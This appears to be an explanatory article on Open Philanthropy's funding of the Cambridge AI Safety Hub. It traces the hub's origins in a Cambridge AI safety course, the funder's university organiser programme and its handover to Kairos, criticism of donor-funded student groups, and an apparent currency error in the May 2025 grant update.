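# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub

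## The Cambridge hub, its origins and its funder

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is a network of students and professionals in Cambridge, England, who work on AI safety. Its main grant from the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy dates from November 2024 and totals $589,903, according to the grant notice, *Cambridge AI Safety Hub*, as updated in May 2025.

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm as they become more capable. Much of it is technical. Researchers try to find out how a system works inside, test it for dangerous behaviour and train it to do what people want. Others work on policy, such as what governments should require of the companies that build the systems.

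The hub's statement of aims, *Mission*, puts technical research first. The hub wants more people, including its own members, to do such research. Cambridge SU, the students' union, lists the hub as working on policy as well. Some members are full-time researchers at Cambridge, so a member's paper is not necessarily a result of the hub's funding.

Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants, totalling $203,959, to the AI Safety Hub, a new British organisation led by Julia Karbing. It was separate from CAISH, despite having almost the same name.

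### The funder

Open Philanthropy's notices describe its grants as "recommended" because other funders pay for most of them. The main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures also keeps a public record of its grants, so the same grant can appear on both websites. For example, both list a small grant for student research in Cambridge in the same words.

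On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the change as part of a plan to work with more donors. The organization had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 before the announcement. Good Ventures had given far more through the partnership, over $4 billion. All the grants to Cambridge discussed here came before the change, so the old name is used for them.

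The CAISH grant belongs to an area that Open Philanthropy called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Open Philanthropy uses "global catastrophic risk" to mean one that could endanger billions of people, and the area focuses especially on AI and biological threats. Capacity building means paying to find, train and connect people who might reduce such risks. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* describes the people the team looks for as possible "helpful partners, critics, and grantees". The team was previously called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

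Money for a student group is supposed to lower the risk from AI through a series of steps. The grant pays an organiser, who runs a course. Some students finish the course, and a few of them take up AI safety who would otherwise have done something else. Some of those few go on to do research or policy work that makes a catastrophe less likely. A grant notice documents only the payment. The hardest step to check is whether the course changed what students went on to do, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Researchers call the difference a grant made, compared with what would have happened without it, its counterfactual effect.

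The idea is also somewhat circular. If a former student wins a grant to do AI safety research, that looks like a success for the course, but Open Philanthropy may well have awarded the grant, acting on the same beliefs that led it to pay for the course.

Coefficient Giving, the funder, says that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less useful for goals such as lowering the probability of a catastrophe. It relies instead on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. Its example is bioterrorism, but the reasoning also applies to a student network in Cambridge and may partly explain why nobody has published a cost-effectiveness estimate for the CAISH grant.

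The grant is ordinary in size by the funder's standards. Before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy reported more than 1,270 capacity-building grants totaling more than $440 million, or roughly $350,000 a grant. A few very large awards raise that average, including $15,961,273 for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors. The work is now under the fund described in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. That fund still pays for career support for students, but its total is $400 million or more across only about 250 grants. Presumably the funder moved many small grants elsewhere or stopped counting them, but it gives no explanation alongside the figures.

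### From a discussion group to a course

Before Cambridge had an AI safety organisation, it had a talk series called *Engineering Safe AI*, about the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually value, known as the value alignment problem. The series archive on Talks.cam, the university's listings site, holds 38 talks, the last from June 2019. Sessions were usually on Wednesday afternoons in a seminar room at the Engineering Department. Adrià Garriga Alonso, the contact for the series, gave five of the final twelve talks. Titles such as "Embedded Agency" and "Ambitious Value Learning" suggest an audience that already knew the literature.

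By 2020 the only regular activity was a discussion group, whose members met to talk about a paper or blog post they had read. (It is not clear whether this was the same group under another name.) The group worked badly as a way into the field. Nobody had settled whether members needed to know machine learning, the technique of training computer systems on data that underlies modern AI. Since Cambridge offered nothing else, everyone came to the same meetings, and regular members each had different large gaps in their knowledge. Newcomers with no background tended to drop out. The people who knew most also got little from the group, because the level of the conversation depended on who turned up. This account comes from the organiser of the course that followed, who had a reason to criticise the group, but it is a believable description of how open reading groups work.

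In November 2020 that organiser discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who offered to write a curriculum. Cambridge Effective Altruism, also called EA Cambridge, ran it as a seminar course. The Cambridge Graduate Union describes the group as a local effective altruism chapter for people interested in how to help others as much as possible through donations or careers.

The first round, from January to March 2021, tested the curriculum on people who could later teach it. Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world signed up. Ngo took five of them through seven weeks of discussion, and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, took the other five. Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily, and applications for a second round opened in late May.

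The organiser expected about 50 applications and got about 260 (he gave the total as 258 in one place and 268 in another). He thought lockdowns in many countries at the time might explain part of the demand for an online course. The organisers accepted 168 people and recruited 28 facilitators, five of whom led two groups each.

The course design addressed the faults of the old discussion group fairly directly. The organisers ranked applicants by their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, and put people of similar level together in groups of about five. Ngo opened the course in mid-July with an introduction to machine learning for participants without that background. For the next seven weeks, each group spent about two hours a week reading and an hour and a half meeting online with its facilitator. Groups interested in AI governance, meaning the laws and institutions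 around AI, replaced the last three weeks' material with readings on that subject. Afterwards, participants could spend around ten hours over four weeks on their own project.

The course originated in Cambridge, but most of its participants and facilitators lived outside Britain, so its results are not about Cambridge students. The participants were not mainly undergraduates either, and the median age of those who answered the feedback survey was 24.

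About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions, which is good for a free online course. The 83 who returned the feedback form put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at an average of 57.5% before the course and 68% after it. The organiser reported this as a 10% increase, but it is a rise of about ten percentage points.

This is weak evidence that the course changed anyone's career. Participants gave both numbers after the course had ended, so the "before" figure is a memory, and people who have just spent seven weeks on a subject may remember being less keen than they were. The organiser had a decent reason for asking afterwards, because applicants have an incentive to exaggerate their commitment and a figure from the application form could have been too high. But this method has its own bias, and the answers are still people's guesses about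 their own future.

A bigger worry is that 85 of the 168 participants did not fill in the course's feedback form, since people who liked a course are more likely to respond. If those 85 were, on average, as likely to work on AI safety after the course as before, the average rise across all participants would be about five points, half the reported figure. There was also no comparison group. The participants had sought out a course on AI safety and already rated their chance of such a career above 50%, so some of them would probably have moved further in that direction over the summer anyway.

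Most survey respondents judged the course to be between two and ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time, though this is nearly impossible to check. After the course, 42% were more worried about AI, 49% were as worried as before, and 5% were less worried. Respondents gave the facilitators 8.4 out of 10 but the projects only 6.6, and many wanted more time or more help with their project. One had become surer that AI safety was the wrong career for them, which a funder ought to count as a useful result too. Fifteen facilitators also gave feedback, and on average they thought one or two people in their group were at least 80% likely to go into the field.

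The organiser added that some participants had gone on to work at machine learning labs or won scholarships from large grantmakers, but he gave no count. Even a short list of names and jobs, checked a year or two later, would have been more useful than the survey averages.

### The founding of the hub and its legal home

For the third round of the course, in early 2022, the organisers hoped to set up in-person groups, partly to help start local AI safety communities. CAISH started in Cambridge later that year, and its first reading groups used the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, which grew out of Ngo's. But no document shows that Cambridge Effective Altruism set up the hub because of the course.

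The hub was founded in September 2022, according to a notice its organiser, Hannah Erlebach, wrote when seeking a successor (Erlebach, 2023). This is the only source for the date, but there is little reason to doubt her, since she was writing less than a year later and had been the hub's only full-time organiser. She does not name a founder. Erlebach is the obvious candidate, but that is an inference from her having run the hub alone.

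According to her notice, anyone who wanted to run the hub from September 2023 had to apply to Open Philanthropy for money through its University Organizer Fellowship, which made small grants to people running student groups. Candidates who could not meet the deadline were to write to Matt Putz, who worked on the funder's capacity-building team. So more than a year before the operating grant, Open Philanthropy already had a large say in who would lead the hub.

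The hub's legal position is easier to trace, at least for recent years. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)*, Cambridge Effective Altruism and Meridian Impact are the same company. It was formed as Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC on 30 September 2021, some weeks after the summer discussions had finished, and was renamed Meridian Impact CIC on 8 May 2024. A CIC, or community interest company, is a British form for businesses that exist to benefit the public, and this one has no shareholders.

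Meridian is also the name of a place, which Open Philanthropy's *Meridian* (2024) describes as "a collaborative space in Cambridge, UK" and which has its own operating grant. The office had the name before the company did, since Erlebach was offering CAISH members use of the Meridian Office in July 2023. Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that the company moved its registered address from Wales to 53-54 Sidney Street, in central Cambridge, in March 2023. CAISH has held events in the same building.

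By early 2025 the hub was part of Meridian in most practical ways. In a recruitment post, Harrison (2025), one of the hub's two directors, told applicants that they would work in the Meridian Office with operational help from the Meridian team, and that Meridian Impact CIC would employ them. That July, in *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership*, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) described itself as "housed under Meridian Cambridge", in a building it shared with more than 100 researchers, technologists and company founders.

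CAISH therefore looks like a project inside a company, with its own name and staff but probably no separate legal status. It is unknown whether this was already the case in 2022. Erlebach's notice does not include her employer's name, and her successor was to live on a fellowship from the funder, which suggests a looser arrangement in the first year.

The CAISH grant and the Meridian grant may therefore well have gone into the same company's accounts. The accounts for the year to 30 September 2025, the first to cover the operating grant, were due at Companies House by 30 June 2026.

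## How Open Philanthropy paid for student groups, 2022 to 2025

Open Philanthropy launched the University Organizer Fellowship in the summer of 2022, shortly before the Cambridge hub began. The fellowship paid organisers and covered their groups' expenses. Applicants did not need to be students or have a university in mind, and they could work part-time or full-time.

Open Philanthropy's pay for organisers was unusual because student societies are mostly run by volunteers. Under an early version of the terms, it offered full-time organisers in Britain £31,800 to £47,800 a year if they were undergraduates and £35,800 to £55,900 if they were not, with part-time organisers paid proportionally. Groups could also request money for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. If those terms still held in 2023, a graduate who took over the Cambridge hub full-time from Hannah Erlebach could have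 expected a salary of £35,800 to £55,900.

Before the fellowship, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports effective altruism groups, paid organisers at a set of "focus universities". It stopped in 2022, explaining that its team had tried to serve these groups, new groups and city groups at once, and had done least well with the focus universities. In January that year, it had asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the support they received from 1 to 7. CEA's activities averaged 4.2, compared with 5.1 for those run by others. The others included Cambridge's online course, presumably the AI safety course or a related one. CEA also worried that it seemed to be in charge of the whole area and was discouraging others from trying things.

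The EA Infrastructure Fund's *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* then directed organisers who wanted pay to the new fellowship too. Open Philanthropy thus became the main source of pay for running a student group, as a result of an effort to avoid having one dominant organisation.

Bergal and Zabel of Open Philanthropy described the new scheme in a launch post. It was open to any university in the world. Unlike CEA, Open Philanthropy didn't offer mentoring or retreats, and referred groups to others for these, including EA Cambridge. It would also fund groups on a much wider range of subjects, such as forecasting, rationality and AI safety.

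Claire Zabel's main argument for including AI safety groups was that people did not need to come to the subject through effective altruism's philosophical reasoning. Most of her colleagues had done so, and had spent years building the same route for others, but she doubted that anyone new to the evidence about AI would choose that approach. They would more likely just tell the relevant people about the risk, since people can think human extinction would be bad without a theory of how to do the most good. She also expected groups to be strongest when their organisers knew and cared about the subject, which was a reason to let organisers choose their group's focus. High pay for organisers also looks less odd in a field that people associate with the technology industry than in a movement known for cost-effectiveness and helping the global poor.

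Asya Bergal, who wrote the part on selection, most wanted organisers who were open-minded and understood their subject. Organisers with a weak grasp of the ideas worried her more if they recruited energetically, because they could misrepresent the ideas to more students. She wanted groups to have a small core of members who held serious discussions, and to spend less effort on attracting more people. By the time of the post, Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly (60%).

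### The case for paying organisers

Zabel started from a survey in which Open Philanthropy had asked people working on the projects it valued most how they came to be doing so. A fairly large fraction gave a lot of credit to a group at their university. But student groups received only about 4 or 5% of all the credit that respondents gave to effective altruist organisations, writings and similar sources. Effective altruism groups as a whole got 6 to 7%, and student groups got two thirds to three quarters of that. Student groups could still be a bargain if they accounted for a smaller share of the cost, which is plausible, but Zabel did not give the costs.

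The credit also varied a lot between universities, even among the top ones, which Zabel took as a sign that good organisers make a large difference. Organisers have to master hard material while young, lead discussions with very bright people, manage their peers and handle personal disputes, often while studying for a degree and without a manager. People who can do all that have other offers, and she had heard of some who took them because the pay was low. Better pay might therefore attract better organisers, who would bring more people into the field.

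Zabel gave an example in which raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour makes the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of middling. A middling group might have less than half as many strong members. She was fairly confident that the raise would be worth the money. For an organiser who works 240 hours a year, it costs $3,600, which comes to $72,000 for each additional very strong group. Whether that is a good price depends on what the members go on to do. Open Philanthropy had estimates of this but did not publish them, partly because they contained sensitive judgments about the value of particular kinds of work.

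The link from pay to quality is the weakest part of the argument. The five points are only an illustration, and Zabel called the programme an experiment worth trying for a few years. The differences between universities are also weak evidence about organisers, because a university with more students already interested in the subject would produce more grateful alumni whoever ran the group. The survey covered people whose work the funder already valued, so it could not show how many others had taken part in a group and done nothing with what they learned.

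Zabel and Bergal raised several doubts themselves. Generous pay might attract people who only wanted the money. Zabel did not mind this in principle ("we're funding work, not feelings"), but she preferred organisers who shared her team's goals, because their results are hard to measure and the team had little time to check them. The spending might also look frivolous. The team might be too stretched to support organisers well, and Zabel admitted she had no great response to this. Bergal added that they could have set the bar too high, if weak organisers do little harm, or too low, if weak organisers put off the most promising students.

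### The amounts and the 2025 rules

From 2022 to April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.87 million to members of the fellowship. Its list of places has 122 entries, from Stanford to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. There are fewer distinct places, because Cambridge appears as both "Cambridge University" and "University of Cambridge", and Durham, Manchester and Edinburgh also appear more than once. The two Cambridge entries could reflect two groups, two grants or inconsistent record-keeping.

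Open Philanthropy did not break the money down by place, so Cambridge's share is unknown. The average is about $48,000 per entry, but one group could spend that much on a single full-time salary, while a group that only wanted food and books might need a tenth of it. The money was also not all for AI safety, since some entries are plainly effective altruism groups, such as the one in Albuquerque.

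At the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy sent effective altruism groups back to CEA, where they had applied before 2022, and kept the AI safety groups in its own programme. It also stopped accepting applications for pay from undergraduates, which Open Philanthropy (2024) called a tough decision. In its surveys, organisers reported that being paid made them more motivated and effective and led them to work longer hours, and a few said they could not have organised without the money. They also reported that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments, and some organisers were reluctant to mention them. Open Philanthropy decided that students who already had to explain unusual ideas about AI should not also have to defend being paid.

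In the comments on the announcement, Oliver Habryka of the nonprofit Lightcone objected that making less cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. Another commenter replied that the calculation should include appearances, since the groups exist to win over newcomers. That seems right for a recruiting programme, but it doesn't address a third commenter's point that unpaid organising favours students with money. This commenter suggested keeping stipends for those in financial need.

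The first version of the announcement ended stipends for graduate students too. Open Philanthropy called this an oversight and corrected it on 21 January 2025. Under the 2025 rules, Open Philanthropy paid group expenses, commonly $2,000 to $10,000 a year. It also paid graduate organisers in Britain £18 to £23 an hour, usually as a lump sum based on the hours they expected to work. Cambridge has three terms of eight weeks, so a graduate student organising for 10 hours a week in term would work 240 hours and receive £4,320 to £5,520. An undergraduate doing the same work would get nothing, but would have received £3,600 to £4,560 under the previous British rate of £15 to £19 an hour.

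Non-students who wanted to organise full-time had to use Open Philanthropy's general application form. By early 2025 CAISH had two directors and a company to employ staff, so it would presumably have had to use that form to seek more money.

### The handover to Kairos

On 22 July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded a year earlier. Open Philanthropy said it still thought student groups did extremely impactful work, but it preferred to move small grants elsewhere when it could and thought Kairos could give organisers more active support. The worry to which Zabel had no great response in 2022 was now one of the reasons for closing the programme.

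Kairos already ran a mentoring scheme for organisers that had started inside CEA, and its Pathfinder Fellowship combines that scheme with funding. Kairos promised each group an initial $500, then funding based on a budget that the organisers draw up with a mentor. Mentors are experienced organisers who hold regular calls with the fellows. When inviting applications, Topaz asked that mentors typically have at least a year's experience of running a university group. Fellows need to know enough to explain the main risks from AI to a beginner. Some graduate students can still get a stipend.

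For groups without their own legal entity, Open Philanthropy used to pay organisers directly. These groups now get a payment card with a spending limit through a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. This simplifies organisers' taxes and makes spending easier to track. Experienced organisers who do not want a mentor can apply for a separate support grant at any time of year.

Kairos said in 2025 that it would fund groups at about the same level as before. That autumn, it reported that its network had grown from a few dozen AI safety groups to nearly 100, and that it had given them more than $1.4 million in grants. Kairos (2026) later reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Kairos was also hiring a dedicated groups team and planned to fund regional organisers who would each support several groups.

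In the same 2026 post, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. That is more than eight times what the old fellowship had recommended by April 2024, but it also has to pay for a research mentorship programme, workshops and an incubator for new organisations, and Kairos did not say how much would go to student groups. Kairos thanked Bergal for "substantially shaping" its strategy. Kairos now selects and mentors the student organisers, but much of the money and some of the thinking still come from the old funder.

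The change may have made little difference to CAISH. Coefficient Giving's closure notice, *University Group Funding*, still directs organisations whose full-time staff run programmes for students to the general form.

### Criticism of donor-funded groups

In July 2023 Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post wrote a critical report on these groups, which the Anchorage Daily News ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). She described rich donors recruiting "an army of elite college students" to fight a hypothetical danger. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into this effort and that student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, and other critics told her that the movement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racist algorithms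 in mortgage lending.

Mike Levine, the funder's spokesman, replied that those harms also deserved a robust response, and that they had the same root as the larger risks: AI systems that do not behave as their makers intended. In a forum thread, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee wrote that the half-billion was a fair total for eight years of spending on AI if effective altruism work was included, but that under 5% of it had gone to student groups and courses. The employee added that only a student who took a year out to organise full-time in an expensive city might get $80,000. A typical budget for an American group was about $7,500, mostly for food and an annual retreat.

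The correction is fair, but it leaves open how much influence the money buys. Open Philanthropy paid organisers because it believed they had an outsized effect on other people, so it can hardly argue that a grant has little effect because it is small. Tiku's main example was Gabriel Mukobi, who planned to "funnel" promising Stanford students towards AI safety work and to avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors". His emails inviting students to a seminar did not mention effective altruism. The paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined student who follows a similar path from a campus reading group to a job at an AI company, with the same community shaping each decision.

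Bergal's preference for open-minded organisers partly addresses this. But Zabel also wanted organisers to be "emotionally bought into the same goals", and someone chosen partly for that may not be the best person to tell a first-year student why the worry about AI could be mistaken. By September 2026 the Trump administration was also attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

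Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, complained instead about how AI safety writers published. They posted their work on forums and revised it in response to comments, which made it readable but bypassed expert review. He told Tiku that it was like an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* made a similar case in late 2025, arguing that much of the field's money comes from a small circle of donors, that its researchers often work and live among friends, and that a few ideas can come to dominate without enough outside scrutiny. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism did not come from an opponent.

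In the field's defence, most academics dismissed this research as fringe until recently, and government agencies have shown little interest in funding it. Peer review is also slow for a subject that changes every few months. Open Philanthropy gave Edwards and a colleague more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative at Stanford, so it did not bypass universities entirely. The complaint only partly applies in Cambridge, because some of the hub's members are researchers at the university.

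A more recent objection comes from people who share the worry about AI. In the comments on Kairos's 2026 announcement, one reader asked how it would stop the people it trained from helping AI companies to move faster. If a shortage of safety researchers is holding the companies back, training more could speed them up. The organiser of a university group replied that Kairos screened for people who cared about the outcome, and that safety work was so neglected that training one safety researcher would probably be worth it even if it meant accidentally training another researcher who made AI more powerful. The reader was not convinced, and wanted a programme that would encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse. Neither had figures on how many former group members work at AI companies.

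## The grants for AI safety work in Cambridge, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended £21,200 (about $25,239) to Cambridge Effective Altruism for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme of several weeks in which experienced supervisors would work with students on AI safety research. Good Ventures lists the grant under "growing and empowering the EA community", but Open Philanthropy's page uses the phrase "people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction" instead. The funder probably reworded the name of the area and changed only one of the pages.

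Neither record mentions CAISH, but the hub probably ran the Labs. It was six months old at the time, and Erlebach listed "a research programme consisting of supervised group projects" among its activities up to summer 2023. Cambridge is unlikely to have had two such programmes in the same year. Companies House also lists the recipient, Cambridge Effective Altruism, as the former name of the company that employed the hub's staff by 2025. However, Erlebach did not use the name "Labs", and Cambridge Effective Altruism had run its own AI safety courses since 2021, so it could have run the Labs too, with the hub only helping.

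The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is easily confused with AI Safety Hub, a separate organisation that ran a programme for students. Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Hub $203,959 for start-up costs and to hire contractors. It then gave £37,359 (about $47,359) for the programme, which would match students with mentors, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*. That summer, participants worked for 12 weeks in groups of three to five, each under a senior researcher, and AI Safety Hub could not afford to pay them (AI Safety Hub, 2023). LASR Labs, in London, says it used to be AI Safety Hub Labs, so it did not grow out of the Cambridge grant. The similar grant amounts add to the confusion, since AI Safety Hub's start-up grant was within $6,000 of CAISH's first operating award.

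No grant record from before November 2024 lists CAISH as the recipient, but the hub may have received money from Open Philanthropy before then. Any award to its organisers through the University Organizer Fellowship would be included in that programme's combined total, not listed separately. Open Philanthropy also sometimes funded a group through a grant to an individual. For example, it gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 (about $11,622) for the OxAI Safety Hub, a new group at Oxford. A similar grant for Cambridge could be recorded under an organiser's name.

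Someone was probably paying the hub's staff before the operating grant. Harrison, the co-director, wrote in February 2025 that he had been working full-time at the hub for about six months, so he started around August 2024. Unless he began unpaid or the grant covered earlier costs, his first few months' salary came from another source.

### The operating grant

In November 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended £164,884 (about $209,765) to CAISH. The hub could spend it on events, programmes, fellowships, retreats, salaries and other expenses. Open Philanthropy did not publish the grant's period, any targets, or a budget showing how much was for teaching and how much for staff.

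The award was more than 20 times $10,000, the upper end of what a student group usually spends in a year. Open Philanthropy was funding a small staffed organisation that worked with students, rather than a student group.

Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended £717,807 (about $957,080) to Meridian over three years, or about £239,000 a year. The listed purposes are almost the same as those of the CAISH grant, with office expenses added, so either grant or both could have funded a retreat or fellowship at the hub. The hub also used Meridian's office and had help from its operations staff, so the CAISH grant leaves out part of what the hub cost to run. That part is hard to estimate because many other people use the building.

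### The increase of May 2025

Open Philanthropy updated the CAISH grant in May 2025 to £298,384, or approximately $589,903. These two figures cannot both be right, because they imply an exchange rate of $1.98 to the pound, a level the pound last reached in 2008. The original award implies a rate of $1.27.

The mistake in the published dollar figure almost certainly came from converting £298,384 at an ordinary rate and adding the first award of $209,765. At the original rate, £298,384 is worth about $379,600. Adding the first award gives about $589,400, only around $530 less than the published figure.

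Most likely, £298,384 is the new total, and someone at Open Philanthropy converted all of it to dollars and then added the first award again. In that case, the hub was awarded about $380,000 altogether, and the headline figure of $589,903 is about $210,000 too high. But Open Philanthropy may instead have made a second award of £298,384 on top of the first. Then the dollar figure would be correct, the pound figure would omit the first award, and the true total would be £463,268.

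The main reason to suspect double counting is that the pound figure rose by exactly £133,500, a round sum that looks like a top-up. Two unrelated budgets, each worked out to the last pound, would differ by a multiple of £500 only about once in 500 times. This is not conclusive, since the hub could have asked for the previous budget again plus a round sum for something new. A slightly different exchange rate on the day of the increase would explain the stray $530 in either case.

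Open Philanthropy's other updates also suggest double counting. In April 2025 it cut two grants for a summer fellowship in Cambridge. One went from £809,000 to £611,738, and Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance*, a copy of the funder's record, lists the new total in pounds and its dollar equivalent at the original exchange rate. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risks Alliance* shows the same pattern for the other cut. If Open Philanthropy handled the CAISH increase the same way, £298,384 is the total and the dollar figure should have been about $379,600. When it combined two awards to an Oxford group in one record, it wrote "two grants totaling".

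The mistake did not affect all of that month's updates. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* describes a grant of £845,790 to a programme that trains machine learning engineers for AI safety work. Open Philanthropy also updated this grant in May 2025, and its dollar figure of $1,037,061 implies a normal exchange rate of $1.23 to the pound.

Open Philanthropy also got the conversion wrong for the summer fellowship grant. It put the £809,000 at about $832,814, a rate of $1.03 to the pound, while Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* gives $1,015,101 for the same grant. The pound figure is therefore safer to use for grants made in pounds.

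### What the money could buy

In February 2025 CAISH had two full-time staff and was looking for a third. *What I Love About AI Safety Fieldbuilding at Cambridge* (Harrison, 2025) gives the salary for the new post as about £45,000 to £56,000 a year. The top of that range is close to the maximum Open Philanthropy had offered full-time British organisers under the early fellowship terms.

If the two existing staff earned the same as the advertised post, their salaries totalled £90,000 to £112,000 a year, or 55% to 68% of the first award if it was for one year. That would have left £53,000 to £75,000 for everything else, including payroll taxes and pensions. A third full-time salary would have raised the total to between £135,000 and £168,000, or 82% to 102% of the award, so the hub could hardly have employed three people for a year and still run much of a programme.

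Harrison gave an end date of June 2025 for the post, with a strong likelihood of continuing until June 2026. The application form, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* (2025), gave an end date of August, with the same prospect of another year. A contract of four to six months is short for a leadership job, particularly one that might require somebody to move to Britain on a visa. The short contract makes sense if the hub had money for one academic year and expected to hear about more, and the increase came in May.

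On this account, the first award paid for roughly the academic year 2024–25, and the increase was at least partly for the year after. But £133,500 would not have covered three full-year salaries even at the bottom of the advertised range, so the hub would have needed savings from the first award, money from another source or a smaller team. A second award of £298,384 would have covered all three salaries with at least £130,000 to spare. This supports the second-award explanation, though the exact £133,500 difference still seems like better evidence than a guess about the hub's staffing.

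By July 2025 the hub was recruiting again, for a programme manager. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Help shape the future of AI safety research in Cambridge* (2025) offered £50,000 to £56,000, a 4% employer pension contribution, lunches and a yearly budget for travel and training. The contract was for 6 to 12 months, with renewal depending on performance. Questions went to a Meridian address, and the job included helping with planning as Meridian grew, so the salary could have come from Meridian's own three-year grant. It is also unclear whether this was an additional post or the hub had failed to fill the one from February.

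If £298,384 was the total, it would have paid the advertised salaries of a three-person team for about two years, or a two-person team for about three, with nothing left for events or food. The hub presumably spent a good part of the money on its programmes, so the grant probably covered less time than that.

### Grants to other groups

The funder's records include several other grants for students and early-career people in Cambridge, and for similar groups at Oxford and Harvard.

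| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Alliance | January 2023 | £815,760, later cut to £661,720 | Summer research fellowship in Cambridge |
| Cambridge Effective Altruism | March 2023 | £21,200 | Cambridge AI Safety Labs |
| Existential Risk Alliance | January 2024 | £809,000, later cut to £611,738 | Summer research fellowship in Cambridge |
| Cambridge Biosecurity Hub | March 2024 | £9,430 | Course and club events |
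| Meridian | September 2024 | £717,807 over three years | Office, staff, events and fellowships |
| CAISH | November 2024 | £164,884, later raised, probably to £298,384 | Staff, events, programmes and retreats |
| Cambridge Biosecurity Hub | November 2024 | £27,363 | Course and club events |
| Oxford AI Safety Initiative | January 2025 | £23,575 | Access to a shared office |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | After March 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach at Harvard |

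Only the Meridian grant has a stated period, so these groups cannot be ranked by yearly income. The records also lack the number of people each grant was meant to reach. Open Philanthropy was funding quite different things, so a larger grant does not mean that it thought better of the recipient.

The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub is the most useful comparison for the cost of a club without paid staff. Biosecurity is protection against dangerous diseases, including engineered ones. Open Philanthropy first gave the group £9,430 for an introductory course and club events. In November, the same month as CAISH's first award, it gave the group almost three times as much for the same purposes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Biosecurity Hub Biosecurity Course and Club Events*. Neither notice mentions salaries. CAISH's first award was six times as large as the group's November grant. Even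 after paying two people for a year, CAISH would have had roughly two to three times the amount of that grant left over. Salaries therefore account for most of the gap, but CAISH also seems to have had a bigger budget for activities.

Open Philanthropy paid separately for the Oxford group's office access. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative* reproduces the record of two grants for access to a shared office, which totaled £23,575 (about $30,520) after an update in September 2025. The headline figure on that copy is still $18,000. The Oxford grants covered a single expense, and the group may have had other income, including through the fellowship, so these figures don't show that Open Philanthropy valued the Cambridge group more than ten times as highly as the Oxford one.

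The summer fellowship is by far the largest programme for early-career researchers in the table. It began under another name. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* lists a grant of $509,543 in March 2022 for a summer programme in Cambridge on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended £815,760 for the next version, which still covered existential risks in general. By 2024 the fellowship focused on AI. Even after the cut, the 2024 grant was about twice CAISH's probable total. If the organisers paid their fellows' living costs, as summer fellowships often do, that could explain much of the difference.

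The two cuts in April 2025 came to £351,302, which is more than CAISH's entire grant after the increase a month later. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy moved the money to CAISH. The grant dates suggest that the 2023 and 2024 fellowships were already over by April 2025, so the organisers may have spent less than they had budgeted.

The Harvard grant is the closest match in purpose, since the $550,000 in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* was for introducing students at one university to AI safety. Depending on how the currency problem is resolved, CAISH received either about $380,000, around 30% less than the Harvard project, or $589,903, 7% more. Either way, the two grants are roughly similar in size, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for a staffed AI safety organisation at a few leading universities while giving most student groups only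 enough for food and books.

The Cambridge in the Harvard group's name is Cambridge, Massachusetts. Open Philanthropy also supported the group in March 2023, the same month as the Labs grant in England. In May 2025, the month of the CAISH increase, the group received another $140,000 for a three-day conference with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. A total for the English city based on a search of the funder's grants for "Cambridge" would include at least $690,000 that went to the American one.

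## What the hub ran and what is known of the results

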